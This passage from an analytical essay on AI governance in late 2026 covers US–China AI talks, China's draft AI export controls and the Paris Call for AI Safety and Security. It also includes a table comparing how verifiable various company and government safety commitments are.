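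Amodei thinks a leading company can instead get others to improve their safety practices. He tells new recruits to let the companies they turned down know which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them, and he says those companies then take more interest in them. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes this method but objects that Anthropic is also racing to superintelligence, which encourages others to do the same. Both effects are probably real, but it is much easier to see a competitor adopt a safety practice than to measure how much competition speeds up its work.

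An AI race between countries has dangers besides a badly built AI. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* warns that it would make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to turn into a war. Lifland proposes that the United States pause research on building better AI as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate a slowdown. If China was determined to race anyway, the United States should resume as slowly as it could without losing. This plan guards against a careless rival, but governments would first try to find out whether the rival would hold back instead of assuming that it won't.

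### What governments have agreed

The American and Chinese governments have begun to talk about AI. After their September 2026 summit, the United States announced a dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed in his November essay. Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. *The AI arms race has a new front* (Thorbecke, 2026) reports that Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details, while China said the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said they had also agreed on human involvement in military decisions made with AI. According to Voice of America, no written statement after the talks included that agreement.

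Distrust is the most likely reason for such modest results. Neither the United States nor China wants to be the only one to slow down, and each is trying to keep technology from the other. Amodei wants the United States to cooperate with China on safety while "holding the line on export controls". In October China proposed its own controls on 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models, agents and computing clusters.

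AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that China's draft export rules would cover deploying restricted models abroad, but not foreigners' access to them through websites or apps. The draft exempts technology already made public through open-source releases or papers. The Chinese commerce ministry says one aim is to prevent misuse. That may be true, but the rules could also protect an advantage over the United States, and a rival government can't easily tell which purpose matters more.

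On 9 November six countries, including France and Canada, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security with ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. The two leading powers, the United States and China, did not sign, and neither did Google or Meta. The signers promised to share alerts about serious incidents and to allow outside testing "where appropriate", but The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) notes that they set no deadlines or common limits on risk.

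The companies that stayed out could be free-riding, if they learn from other companies' alerts without sharing their own. They might also think the agreement pointless or harmful, and their absence alone doesn't show which reason applies. Google and Meta can't justify their absence by saying that signing would have restricted them but not their competitors, since the Call demanded so little and two of their main competitors signed it.

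Two weeks later the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, called on countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, with independent oversight. Altman had asked the UN Security Council for shared standards in September. It is too early to know how governments will respond to Guterres.

A promise helps rivals trust each other only if someone can tell when one of them breaks it. The steps taken in late 2026 differ a good deal in how easily anyone could tell if a promise was broken.

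| Step | What outsiders could check | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's 14-day wait | when the company starts using a new model for research, if evaluators have enough access | any penalty, or a promise to continue |
| OpenAI's proposed limits | companies' perplexity scores | a limit, a checker and a penalty |
| White House accord | audits, if companies publish them | any legal duty |
| US–China incident channel | whether each government reports incidents that the other learns of | any limit on development |
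| Shenzhen talks | almost nothing | a written agreement on military decisions |
| Paris Call | whether signers share alerts | deadlines, common limits and the two leading powers |
| China's draft export controls | licences and registrations | a final list, and any limit on development within China |

Anthropic's promise is among the easier ones to check, because the company has begun working with embedded evaluators, outside experts with roughly the same access as employees. Amodei wants the law to require this of every leading company. Only the Chinese export controls would have the force of law, and they are meant to restrict what China shares with other countries, not how quickly it develops AI.

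Scher, Abecassis and colleagues propose a much stronger agreement, in which the United States and China would lead a coalition that limits the scale of AI training and bans dangerous research, while people could go on using today's safe applications. Verification is central to the plan because the parties don't trust each other. It would let governments see who had broken the agreement, as did the fixed quotas that held Napoleon's enemies together in 1814. But Napoleon's enemies agreed that he had to be stopped, whereas the American and Chinese governments have not yet agreed that AI development is dangerous enough to limit.
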